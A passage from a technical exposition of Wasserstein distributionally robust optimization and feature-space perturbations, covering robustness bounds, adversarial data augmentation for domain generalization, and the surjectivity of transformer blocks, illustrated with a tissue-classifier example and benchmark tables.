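| Tumours become rarer | infinite | infinite |

Both sets easily include a small change to every image. A per-example limit works poorly for rare but large changes, such as a folded tissue sample, because it has to be large enough to cover the most extreme image.

A small average budget allows some changes to the labelling rule, even when the transport distance between different labels is infinite. Suppose that 1% of the images are tumours whose features move from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), the features of normal tissue. No f-divergence ball in feature space includes this shift, but its average transport distance is only 0.02. Reversing the labels of many images that lie far from the other class would require a much larger budget.

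Changing group proportions requires a large radius. To make all four feature combinations equally common, 30% of the images have to move by 2 units, which averages 0.6 over all images. The bound at that radius is 0.77, while the reweighting bound and the actual loss are both 0.25.

Neither set includes changes in class prevalence at any radius, because probability cannot move between classes. Using a finite penalty for changing labels would include these changes, but it would also include distributions where images keep their features but have the wrong label.

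### Two meanings of the radius

A radius measured from the training sample has to cover both the distance from the sample to P (sampling error) and the distance from P to Q (the real shift). By the triangle inequality, a radius equal to their sum is enough to include Q.

More data reduce the sampling error, but slowly in high dimensions. In the classical analysis that Kuhn and colleagues review, the radius needed to include P with high probability shrinks like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d > 2 is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. This rate is essentially the best possible for distributions in general.

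Linear models avoid the problem because only movement along the direction of the weights affects the score. In that one dimension the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. Other analyses reach the same rate by bounding the risk for a particular class of models, without requiring the ball to contain P.

Real images also vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST's handwritten digits, 26 for CIFAR-10's small photographs, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet's larger ones. If these numbers replaced d in the classical rate, halving the radius would still take about 8,000 times as much data for MNIST and about 67 million times as much for CIFAR-10.

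Liu, Wang and colleagues found that when Wasserstein DRO ignores sampling error, robustness on test data starts to deteriorate partway through training, as it does in ordinary adversarial training. They reduced the deterioration by limiting each source of error separately, letting the data first move within a Wasserstein radius and the result then differ from Q by a limited Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their guarantee requires a divergence limit that can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, so it too depends on the data being simpler than their dimension suggests.

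More training data do not shrink the distance from P to Q, so Li and colleagues analyse a radius r that need not shrink either. They measure excess loss on Q, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable there. For DRO, their bound has three parts:

- L times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball
- a penalty that grows with r
- a remainder that does not depend on r

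For ERM, the first part of the bound is L times the full distance from P to Q, and there is no penalty. With a shift of 0.3 and a radius of 0.2, DRO reduces the distance in the first part from 0.3 to 0.1, but its penalty applies even if the shift never happens. The sampling error in the remainder shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the data are bounded, regardless of dimension. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that DRO will do better than ERM on a given Q.

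Developers still have to choose the radius r, and they often try several values and keep the one that works best on validation data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that a ball with a heuristically chosen radius is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* proposes using one model to predict the ball's centre and another to predict its radius. A calibration step then adjusts the radius on held-out cases until it is large enough for a chosen share of them. That share carries over to new cases only if they resemble the held-out ones.

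### Why the bounds become too high

Euclidean distance adds up small changes across many pixels. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves the image by 2.24. Changing every pixel in a 20 by 20 patch by 0.112 moves it equally far. A radius that allows a barely visible change in brightness can therefore allow a change that hides a faint shadow on an X-ray.

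Euclidean distance also treats all directions alike. In the tissue example, the direction that lowers a tumour's score fastest changes z1 twice as much as z2, so the worst case mostly alters the disease signal rather than the scanner's style. Reducing the weight on z2 from 0.5 to 0 would make the classifier unaffected by changes in style, but would lower the weight norm only from 1.118 to 1.

A larger radius can make a model rely more on the scanner. In the simplified data, which are cleaner than real data, z1 alone separates the classes, so a head with weights (1, 0) has no training loss. DRO gives this head at a radius of 0.2, but at a radius of 0.5 it gives weights of about (0.84, 0.16), because the norm penalty favours spreading weight over both features and style agrees with diagnosis in 80% of the training images. When the new scanner removes this correlation, the average hinge loss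 is 0 for the first head and 0.16 for the second. Avoiding this requires a transport cost that differs by direction, and choosing one requires knowing how the data arise.

For deep networks, the Lipschitz constant can also be greatly overestimated. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that estimating it often means estimating a constant for each layer. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, multiplying their constants gives 1,024, even if the network never stretches a distance that much. If the training loss is 0.10 and guessing gives a loss of 0.5, the bound would then be no better than guessing for any radius above 0.0004.

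A single Lipschitz constant also doesn't capture how a function behaves over long distances. Chu points out that the activation functions ReLU and tanh have the same Lipschitz constant but not the same robustness. The output of tanh stays between −1 and 1, so moving 1% of the inputs, however far, changes its average output by at most 0.02, while the average output of a ReLU has no such limit.

For each distance t, Chu's alternative finds the most that any training example's loss can rise when the example moves by at most t. It then draws the lowest concave curve on or above these values. The curve's value at the radius is an upper bound on how far the worst-case risk exceeds the training loss. This bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, so it applies even to the error rate, where each example's loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A related construction gives a lower bound.

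In the simplified tissue data, the images nearest the boundary are 0.447 away from it. For a radius of 0.2, Chu's method bounds the worst-case error between 21% and 45%, and the exact value is 28.2%. The upper bound depends on the most sensitive training example, so a single correctly classified image right next to the boundary would raise it to 100%. The method is better suited to losses that change gradually. In a regression experiment on real data, a layer-by-layer version of it gave a tighter bound than the usual Lipschitz one. This version was also more informative than an estimate from the gradient of the loss, which is accurate only for very small radii and is not a true upper bound.

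### Keeping the worst case close to the data

A tighter calculation does not remove unrealistic distributions from the ambiguity set. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that such distributions are especially likely to be the worst case because they violate the real relationship between inputs and labels. Training against them pulls the model away from that relationship.

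Their method links each training example to its nearest neighbours and moves probability only between linked examples. Neighbouring examples therefore get similar weights, and an isolated example with a wrong label cannot easily get a large one. However, all the probability stays on the training examples, so the method cannot include new inputs. It uses distance only to decide which reweightings count as small changes.

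The new method was tested on a version of MNIST where the classifier has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One fifth of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that relied only on shape could reach about 80% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 85% of the training images, and this association was completely reversed in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 11.6% with ERM, 33.5% with Wasserstein DRO, 42.0% with chi-squared DRO and 69.6% with the new method. Wasserstein DRO fitted every training image, including those with wrong labels.

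In a simulated regression task, a misleading feature had one relationship with the target in 95% of the training data and the opposite relationship in the rest. On test data with the rarer relationship, the typical error was 0.84 to 0.89 for both ERM and Wasserstein DRO, and 0.48 to 0.51 for the new method. However, the new method raised the error on the majority of the training data from 0.34 to 0.49.

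The method works only if the links follow the structure of the data. The results were similar with 5 and 20 neighbours per example. With 100 neighbours, links connected the two groups, and test error rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. If every example is linked to every other and the radius is unlimited, the method reduces to a form of Kullback-Leibler DRO.

### Doing without a fixed radius

A developer may find it easier to say how much loss is acceptable than how far the data might move. Robust satisficing starts from a target loss τ, usually set slightly above the lowest achievable training loss. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, describe how it then looks for the model with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

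R(f, Q) ≤ τ + k·W(P̂, Q),

where P̂ is the training sample. The number k, called the fragility, is never larger than the Lipschitz constant L. No Q is excluded, so coverage is not a condition, but the bound rises with distance and eventually becomes vacuous.

With a linear head, the hinge loss and features that can take any value, k is the norm of the weights. Robust satisficing then minimizes the norm while keeping the training loss at or below τ, and DRO minimizes the training loss plus ρ times the norm, so both make the same trade-off. In the simplified tissue data, a target of 0.133 gives weights of (0.67, 0.33), two thirds of the original weights. The guarantee is 0.133 + 0.745·W, which is informative up to a distance of 0.49. The head still relies on the scanner because the distance is still Euclidean.

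The two methods can differ when the developer has only partial knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues find that DRO is preferable when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, since the size can serve as the radius. Robust satisficing can have the tighter bound when the direction is known and the developer greatly underestimates the size. In a stock-planning problem with rising demand and such an underestimate, robust satisficing led to lower total costs than DRO, as long as ordering stock in advance was cheap.

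Another option is to ask how small a shift would make an existing model fail. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, fix an unacceptable level of risk and compute the smallest change to the data that reaches it. For the tissue classifier, reaching an error rate of 50% takes an average movement of at least 0.49. The developer can compare this number with what is known about a new hospital, but the calculation provides no information about that hospital.

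Their method allows both movement and reweighting, and penalizes each separately. When predicting income from census data, adversarially trained networks withstood more movement, while networks trained to focus on high-loss examples withstood more reweighting. Both were more stable than networks trained with ERM under either kind of change.

Letting only one input variable move at a time in the same calculation shows which variable a model is most sensitive to. On the income task, a neural network with 82% accuracy was most sensitive to the variable recording whether a person was American Indian, and its accuracy for the worst-performing racial group was 72%. Adversarial training improved that group's accuracy more when it perturbed only this variable than when it perturbed all the race variables.

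## Measuring the movement in learned features

A faint brightening can count as much in pixel distance as a patch that hides a shadow. Feature distance may work better if the network has learned to respond to the shadow and ignore the brightness. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) kept the Wasserstein ball but measured movement in the features of the network being trained. The goal was for a network trained on one dataset to perform well on datasets the developer has never seen.

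Their features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the head h is a single linear layer. Moving a training pair (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

c = ½·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² if y′ = y, and infinity if y′ ≠ y.

The feature-space distance D_g(P, Q) is the lowest average cost of turning P into Q, and the ambiguity set contains every Q with D_g(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Recolouring an image has zero cost if its features stay the same. The cost is half the squared distance that the features move, so the average distance r is at most √(2ρ). For example, if ρ = 0.125, r is at most 0.5.

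### Training on the hardest nearby images

Like Sinha and colleagues in pixel space, Volpi and colleagues fix a price γ on movement instead of a radius. They look for the network f that minimizes

sup over Q of { R(f, Q) − γ·D_g(P, Q) }.

By the same duality as before, this splits into a separate search for each training image. The training loop, with the settings used for recognizing digits, is:

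1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current dataset.
2. Hold the network fixed and change the pixels of sampled images by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.

After K rounds, the network trains on the enlarged dataset. A later round can start from an image that an earlier round already changed, so images can drift further in total than they would under the penalty in any one round.

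The infinite cost of changing a label has no effect in this loop. Every changed image keeps its old label, and nothing checks that it still shows the same digit. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) use the same cost in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* and explicitly assume that the label remains correct as long as the steps are small enough.

Volpi and colleagues describe the loop as heuristic. Gradient ascent may miss the worst image, so the losses it finds are not an upper bound on the worst case.

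### What the worst case does to the features

Volpi and colleagues also prove where the worst image ends up in feature space. If an image has features z, the worst-case features are approximately

z + (1/γ)·(I − H/γ)⁻¹·∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, H is the matrix of second derivatives and I is the identity matrix. This is a regularized Newton step. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, H corrects for curvature, and a high price γ keeps the step short. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a γ larger than the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

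It also requires every feature vector to be reachable, meaning that some input produces it. Searching over images is then the same as searching over all feature vectors. If some vectors are unreachable, a bound computed over all of them is still correct, but it could be too high because the worst real image may be less harmful than the formula implies.

In the tissue example, suppose a tumour image has features (1, −1) and a score of 0.5. The hinge loss has a kink, so we use the smooth logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·s)) instead. With γ = 1, the Newton step moves the features to about (0.47, −1.27). The exact worst case is (0.45, −1.27), where the score falls to about −0.18 and the classifier misses the tumour. With γ = 10, the features move only to (0.96, −1.02).

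As before, the step changes the disease signal more than the scanner's style, because the ball treats all feature directions alike.

For a network that outputs class probabilities p_j, the worst case adds roughly

(1/2γ)·‖w_y − Σ_j p_j·w_j‖²

to the loss of each example, where w_j holds the head's weights for class j and y is the correct class. This penalty disappears when the network assigns all its probability to the correct class, so it mainly affects uncertain examples. A standard penalty on the size of the weights applies regardless of how certain the network is.

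### Which shifts the ball contains

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant K, so features move at most K times as far as the input. Any transport plan then moves mass at most K times as far in feature space as in input space. The feature ball of radius r around P therefore contains every Q that has the same class proportions as P and lies within r/K of P in input distance.

For these shifts, the feature-space bound is no better than the input-space bound. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the features, the feature-space bound is the training loss plus L·r. As a function of the input, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L·K, so the input-space bound at radius r/K is the training loss plus L·K·(r/K) = L·r.

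Measuring movement in feature space helps when a shift is large in pixels but small in features. The faint brightening in the earlier example moved an image by 2.24 in input space. If K = 10, a feature radius of 0.2 guarantees coverage only up to an input distance of 0.02, far less than 2.24. But if the features of the brightened images move by only 0.05, the shift is well inside the ball. With an average hinge loss of 0.10 in training and L = 1.118, the bound is then 0.16. The input-space bound for the same shift is about 25, which is too large to be useful.

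The ball can also exclude shifts that are small in pixels. With K = 10, moving an image by 0.1 could move its features by as much as 1. Whether a hospital's images fall inside the ball therefore depends on how the trained network maps them to features, not just on K.

The measured movement also depends on the layer, since a new scanner causes only a small change in a layer that has already removed most of the style. The last hidden layer is the natural place for this bound because only the head comes after it. Methods that imitate style changes by perturbing features directly often work much earlier in the network. *Rethinking Feature Perturbation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2026) perturbs features in the early layers of an object detector, which strongly represent low-level properties that vary between datasets.

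### A radius without units

Pixels have a fixed scale, but a network can change the scale of its features without changing any prediction. In the tissue example, double both features and halve the head's weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25). Every score stays the same, and so does the training loss of 0.10. The norm of the weights falls from 1.118 to 0.559, and the bound at radius 0.5 falls from

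0.10 + 0.5 × 1.118 = 0.66 to 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.559 = 0.38.

The guarantee has gone from vacuous to informative, although the classifier is the same, because the new ball contains fewer shifts. A scanner that used to move the features by 0.5 now moves them by 1, and at radius 1 the bound is 0.66 again. Multiplying the features by 100 would bring the bound at radius 0.5 down to 0.106.

This loophole matters when the feature map and the head train together. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They noted that a network could make perturbations of a fixed size insignificant by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, they rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead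 makes the perturbation radius for each word proportional to the length of its embedding.

The training loop of Volpi and colleagues lacks such a safeguard, but it does leave out the most direct incentive to inflate the features. It updates the weights using only the gradient of the loss on the changed images. This is not the exact gradient of their objective, because the objective also includes distances between features, and any update to g changes those distances. The missing term would favor moving the features of original and changed images further apart, which scaling up all the features would achieve.

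Standardizing each feature separately does not fully solve the problem. In the simplified tissue data, both features are 1 or −1, and each already has a standard deviation of 1. We can replace them with their sum and difference, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and adjust the head so that every score stays the same. The norm of the weights then rises to 1.36, and the bound at radius 0.5 rises from 0.66 to 0.78.

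Freezing the feature map keeps the scale of distances in feature space constant, so a developer can measure how far the features move between known hospitals or scanners and compare that distance with the robustness radius. A radius chosen for one network is still meaningless for another, because the other network's features may have a different scale.

### Information that the features discard

When a feature map ignores more of the image, more pixel changes add nothing to the distance. In the extreme case, g gives every image the same features. Every Q with the same class proportions as P is then at distance zero, and the bound holds for all of them without any increase. But the classifier also gives every image the same answer, so with two equally common classes the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

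Problems also arise when g discards something that seemed irrelevant in training. Take the rare tumour from the reweighting example, which has the same features as normal tissue, (−1, −1). Suppose that these tumours make up 5% of a new hospital's images and replace an equal share of the normal images with those features. The distribution of features is unchanged, so comparing only the features gives a distance of zero and suggests an average hinge loss of 0.10. The actual loss is 0.225, because each missed tumour has a loss of 2.5.

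With labels included, the distance is infinite, because tumours now make up 55% of the images instead of 50%. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this hospital.

The distance can be finite if the class proportions stay the same. Suppose 5% of the images are hidden tumours with the features (−1, −1), and another 5% are normal images to which the network gives the features of typical tumours, (1, 1). The distribution of features alone is again unchanged, but the feature-label distance is 0.28. The bound at that distance is 0.42, and the actual loss is 0.35. Someone could measure this shift with labels from the new hospital, but could not detect it from the features alone.

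In both cases, the rule for labelling the images themselves may be unchanged. A pathologist who sees the whole image would label it just as before. The shift is then a covariate shift in the input, but it changes the labelling rule in feature space. Feature distance works as intended only if g keeps all the information that determines the label on both P and Q.

*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2025) uses a criterion of this kind, requiring a representation to explain almost as much of the variation in the label as the full input does. Passing this test on the training data is not enough, because the rare tumour doesn't occur there and a feature map can ignore it without explaining any less of the variation.

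### Charging extra for some directions

Wang and colleagues do not make every change free that the representation ignores. They keep the ordinary cost of moving the input and add a further charge for changing the representation. For a single direction θ, the squared cost of moving x to x′ is

‖x′ − x‖² + λ·(θ·(x′ − x))².

The direction θ comes from outside knowledge, such as models trained on related datasets, so the network cannot shrink the transport cost by rescaling its own features. A larger λ means more confidence that this part of the data will stay stable. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary Wasserstein DRO, and at λ = ∞ the representation cannot change. With a linear head and the hinge loss, the worst-case risk is still the training loss plus the radius times a norm of the weights, but a positive λ reduces the contribution of the weight along θ to that norm.

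Suppose the input in the tissue example consists of the two features, z1 is the stable direction, and λ = 3. Moving z1 by one unit then counts as the same distance as moving z2 by two. For the original weights (1, 0.5), the norm falls from 1.118 to 0.707, which lowers the bound at radius 0.5 from 0.66 to 0.45.

The new cost also changes which head DRO selects. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 0.5, the weights for the simplified data were about (0.84, 0.16), so the classifier relied partly on the scanner. With λ = 3, they are (1, 0), and the worst-case loss is 0.25. This works because we specified that z1 carries the disease signal. If we had specified z2 by mistake, the same formula would have favoured the scanner.

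### The digit experiments

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on four other sets of digits: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits), and USPS (handwritten digits from American mail). The table gives percent accuracy for ERM and for their method after four rounds at three values of the distance penalty.

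| Test set | ERM | γ = 0.000001 | γ = 1 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

The method improved accuracy by three to six points on the first three sets and lowered it slightly on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since the loop searches for difficult images far from the training data. Accuracies varied by about one to three points between runs, so the USPS drop is less certain than the gains.

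Raising the penalty γ by a factor of ten billion changed no accuracy by more than 1.2 points. At the lowest γ, movement in feature space is barely penalized, and the limit of 15 gradient steps presumably does more than the penalty to keep the images close to the originals. That γ is also too low for the Newton approximation to apply. The experiment therefore supports training on difficult variants of the images, but provides little evidence about the feature-space radius. The reported results include only accuracies, so they don't show whether the worst-case bound was informative for any of the test sets.

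Volpi and colleagues also compared feature distance with pixel distance, using one round and γ = 10,000 for both. Feature distance gave better results on unseen data, scoring 30.0% on SVHN, 56.7% on MNIST-M, 42.2% on SYN and 77.8% on USPS. But the two distances have different units, so the same penalty γ does not allow the same amount of movement in each space. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how far the images moved.

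Without data from the place of deployment, there is no obvious way to choose γ. Volpi and colleagues trained seven networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the network with the most confident prediction. This was more accurate than the single networks in several settings, though not on USPS. Ordinary validation does not help much, because it uses images from the training distribution. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes validating on images altered by a broad range of transformations. Accuracy on these images correlated strongly with accuracy on unseen datasets, and using them to choose between methods improved accuracy by 15.4% relative to ordinary validation.

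In a second experiment, networks labelled every pixel of computer-generated street scenes. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. When the networks were trained on highway scenes, the method did better than ERM in all 50 combinations of training weather, test city and test weather. For training on highways at night, it raised the average score in a city modelled on New York from 11.7 to 20.5. However, when the networks were trained on that city in spring, the method did worse than ERM in nine of ten test conditions.

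### Allowing more variation

Later researchers found that the changed images stayed too close to the training data. Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, plotted them in feature space and saw that most lay near the original MNIST images and covered little of the four test sets. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) says that such methods often make only local changes.

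*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the feature cost but adds a reward for images that make the network uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the network is certain and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. Since entropy is never negative, adding it can only raise the worst-case value for each example, so an exact calculation would still give a correct upper bound on the risk, but a looser one.

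*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) argues that the feature cost severely limits how far images can move. The paper's method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images, then rewards changed images that this network reconstructs badly. The reward moves images away from the training data in pixel space, while the feature cost keeps them close in feature space. The distance between the original and changed data rose from 0.032 to 0.078. Removing the reward lowered average accuracy on the digit sets from 59.5% to 55.4%, while removing the feature cost lowered it only to 58.7%.

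Zheng and colleagues also kept the feature cost but replaced pixel-by-pixel changes with combinations of up to three standard transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. Their method searches for the settings that maximize the loss minus the cost. The next table compares the accuracies they report for the methods after training on MNIST. "Random transformations" refers to RandAugment, a standard method that uses no feature distance.

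| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 35.5 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 42.6 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 59.3 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 42.6 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| Random transformations | 54.8 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 77.3 | 66.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 67.5 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |

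Random transformations alone did better than all three methods that search over pixels, so the choice of possible changes mattered more here than measuring them in feature space. The remaining gap of almost 14 points between random transformations and the method of Zheng and colleagues could come from the search for difficult settings, the feature cost or the additional loss terms in training.

The advantage was smaller on a harder task, in which models had to recognize 345 kinds of object after training on photographs and were tested on other styles such as paintings and sketches. Average accuracy was 24.3% for Volpi and colleagues' method, 26.3% for random transformations and 27.1% for Zheng and colleagues' method. According to *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), adversarial methods cannot cover arbitrary styles very different from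 the training data. The paper instead uses a text-to-image model to generate more varied images.

These variants produce more varied images, but two of them define smaller ambiguity sets. Qiao and colleagues require a distribution to be within ρ of P in feature space and at least a certain distance from P in pixel space. Zheng and colleagues require it to be within the feature radius and to result from their transformations. For the same feature map and radius, the original ball contains every distribution in either set.

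A set that excludes changes no camera or scanner would produce lets the developer use a larger radius before the bound becomes vacuous, but the developer must still show that the set includes the real shift.

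## Whether feature perturbations resemble natural shifts

Volpi and colleagues searched over pixels and used features only to measure the change, so every feature vector their networks trained on came from an actual image. Other methods, such as latent adversarial training, perturb the features directly, and the resulting vector may not correspond to any input. Vectors that no input can produce can make the bound too high and the trained model conservative.

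Even if each vector in the perturbation set comes from some input, the set may not contain the change from one hospital to the next. Researchers can test this coverage indirectly by checking whether models that withstand perturbations are also more accurate under natural shifts, which arise when people collect new data rather than when an algorithm searches for a harmful change.

### Feature vectors that no input can produce

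Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No input can then produce the features (0.3, −0.1), but a ball around (0.3, 0) can contain them. The more features are zero, the more likely a perturbation is to make at least one negative. If 20 features are zero and a perturbation raises or lowers each one independently with equal probability, the chance that none becomes negative is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

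Pixel values also have limits, so the features of a continuous network are bounded. The worst case for an average movement budget can exceed these bounds, because it moves a tiny share of the examples extremely far. Suppose that the feature map in the tissue example can produce any values between −1 and 1 but none outside that range. For the simplified data, this restriction lowers the worst-case hinge loss from 0.324 to 0.30 at a budget of 0.2, and from 0.659 to 0.590 at a budget of 0.5, which is still vacuous. Most of the harm here comes from vectors inside the permitted range.

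Text inputs restrict the reachable features further. A language model reads text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector called its embedding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of up to ten tokens. Each prompt produces one hidden state at its last position. A ball of any radius around such a state contains infinitely many vectors, so prompts of that length can produce almost none of them.

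However, a nearby reachable state may be good enough, because replacing a perturbed state with a reachable one at distance d changes the loss by at most L·d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Counting prompts gives only a rough idea of d. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, a coarse grid with two values per number has about 10^231 points, far more than the number of ten-token prompts. Prompts of 50 tokens outnumber the grid points, but their hidden states may not be spread evenly over the space.

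### The surjectivity theorem

A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that several standard parts of neural networks have this property. Their main theorem concerns an arrangement found in most modern transformers, the type of network behind language models. A block normalizes its input x, applies a continuous function f and adds the result to x:

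B(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Layer normalization (LN) keeps the length of its output within a fixed limit, however long its input x is. Because f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) also has a maximum, M, so the block can move x by at most M.

In one dimension, surjectivity follows almost immediately. As x goes from very negative to very positive, so does the output, and because the output changes continuously, it takes every value.

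In more dimensions, producing a chosen output y requires an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point, which is the required x. The argument uses nothing about f except continuity, so training cannot remove the property. A composition of surjective blocks is also surjective, so the result extends to a stack of transformer blocks.

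Without the normalization and the added input, the result can fail. The table summarizes what Jiang and Haghtalab prove about different blocks.

| Block | Reaches every output? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous function, with normalization before it and its input added back | Yes | It moves its input by a limited amount |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always | Each output grows without limit as the input at its position grows |
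| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network alone | Not almost always | If all the weights into one output are positive, that output has a lower limit |
| Standard (softmax) attention alone | Not almost always | For some parameters, a limit on the first output also limits the second |
| Any block that ends with layer normalization | No | It can produce only normalized vectors |

"Almost always" allows exceptions only for parameter settings and outputs that have zero volume among all the possibilities. A block that is "not almost always" surjective fails for a larger set of parameters, although a particular trained network of that kind may still reach every output.

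### Prompts and photographs

The theorem allows any vector as input, but a person typing a prompt can only supply embeddings of existing tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

Their experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, also used freely chosen vectors. They took 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 sequences of random words. In all 45 cases, they used gradient descent, one position at a time, to find input vectors from which the last layer decoded the target words. This confirms that GPT-2 can be steered to arbitrary text from its embedding space, but the input vectors need not match any tokens.

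Surjectivity also fails when a model feeds its own output back as the next input. In the version Jiang and Haghtalab analyse, the model feeds back the output vector itself. Each block moves a vector by a limited amount, so the second output vector always lies within a fixed distance of the first. No input can produce a pair of outputs farther apart than that, whatever the parameters.

Pixel values are limited, so image inputs have length at most some B. A stack of blocks that moves each input by at most M then produces outputs of length at most B + M, so it cannot reach every vector. Many image classifiers also lack the structure the theorem requires, or end with a ReLU or a normalization step.

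Even a reachable feature vector may come only from images that look like noise. Jiang and Haghtalab note that some outputs may require very large or highly atypical inputs. A hospital's images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, so the fact that some array produces a perturbed feature vector is not evidence that a patient's scan will. For a guarantee about deployment, it is more useful to compare perturbed features with the features of natural inputs.

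### How far interventions move hidden states

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often alter a hidden state and observe how the output changes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined whether the altered states still resemble natural ones. They compared three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average hidden states of two conditions.
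- A sparse autoencoder replaces a hidden state with a reconstruction built from a small number of learned components.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions that seem to encode a variable, then copies the values along these directions from one hidden state to another.

The researchers applied all three methods to language models from the Llama family and used the full hidden states to measure the Wasserstein distance between altered and natural states. For every method, this distance was greater than the distance between natural states.

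Copying feature values from one natural state into another can create an unnatural state, even when each value is common. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Correlated features do not fill such a box, so a perturbation can leave the natural distribution while each feature stays within its usual range.

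The distances in these interventions do not carry over to adversarial perturbations of a fixed radius, because the interventions were not limited in that way. Some published interventions multiply feature values by as much as 15, far more than a small radius would allow. The experiments do show that an altered state can produce the expected behaviour without resembling a natural state, so plausible outputs are not evidence that a perturbation is realistic.

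### When an unnatural state matters

Some departures have no effect on the output. In the tissue example, the head computes z1 + 0.5·z2, so raising z1 by 0.5 and lowering z2 by 1 moves the features by 1.118 but leaves the score unchanged. This change lies in the head's null space, the set of changes that the head maps to zero. Grant and colleagues classify such departures as harmless for claims about the layer's overall output. They are also harmless for a robustness bound, because they cannot raise the loss without changing the score.

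An unnatural state can cause harm by activating part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which four features feed into three ReLU units. The score is the sum of their outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching is meant to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

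| State | Features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after patching | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
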